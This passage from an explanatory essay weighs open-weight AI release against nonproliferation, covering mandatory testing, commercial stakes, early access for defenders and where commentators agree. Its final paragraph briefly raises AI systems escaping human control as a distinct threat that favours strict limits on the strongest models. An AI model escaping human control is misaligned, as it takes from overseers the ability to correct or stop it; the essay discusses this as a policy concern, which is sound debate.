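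Mandatory testing limits the spread only if a government can block a model that fails. If an open model had a dangerous ability that its developer couldn't remove, the government would ban that release, though not open weights in general. Amodei and the signatories therefore disagree mainly about how often such bans would occur and who should bear the burden of proof.

Both sides have money at stake. The Next Web points out that Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance over the alleged distillation of Fable. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power to run them. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

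Early access for defenders is a compromise between open release and permanent restriction. A developer keeps a model closed for some months and lets selected organisations use it to find and fix software flaws, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small agencies remain poorly defended. Access alone would protect the best-defended organisations first, since a large software company can put a new model to work within days, while a rural hospital may have nobody to install the resulting fixes.

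### Where the two sides agree

The two sides often disagree less than their labels suggest. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start, which she also supports. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure and accept that testing before release could give defenders time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite DNA screening as a model for AI safeguards, and Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all want more DNA screening.

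They also have reason to agree that delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to build defences. A government that restricts models for a year but spends nothing on defences only postpones the danger, while one that plans defences but allows every capability to be released immediately may not have time to build them. A sensible test of any proposed restriction is therefore whether it comes with a list of work to finish, a budget and a deadline.

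They differ most over AI systems that escape human control. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of machines more capable than their makers. If that danger is real, the most advanced systems will pose it first, and limits on those systems are easier to enforce. One can therefore reasonably favour both adapting to the spread of today's abilities and strictly limiting the development of much stronger ones.
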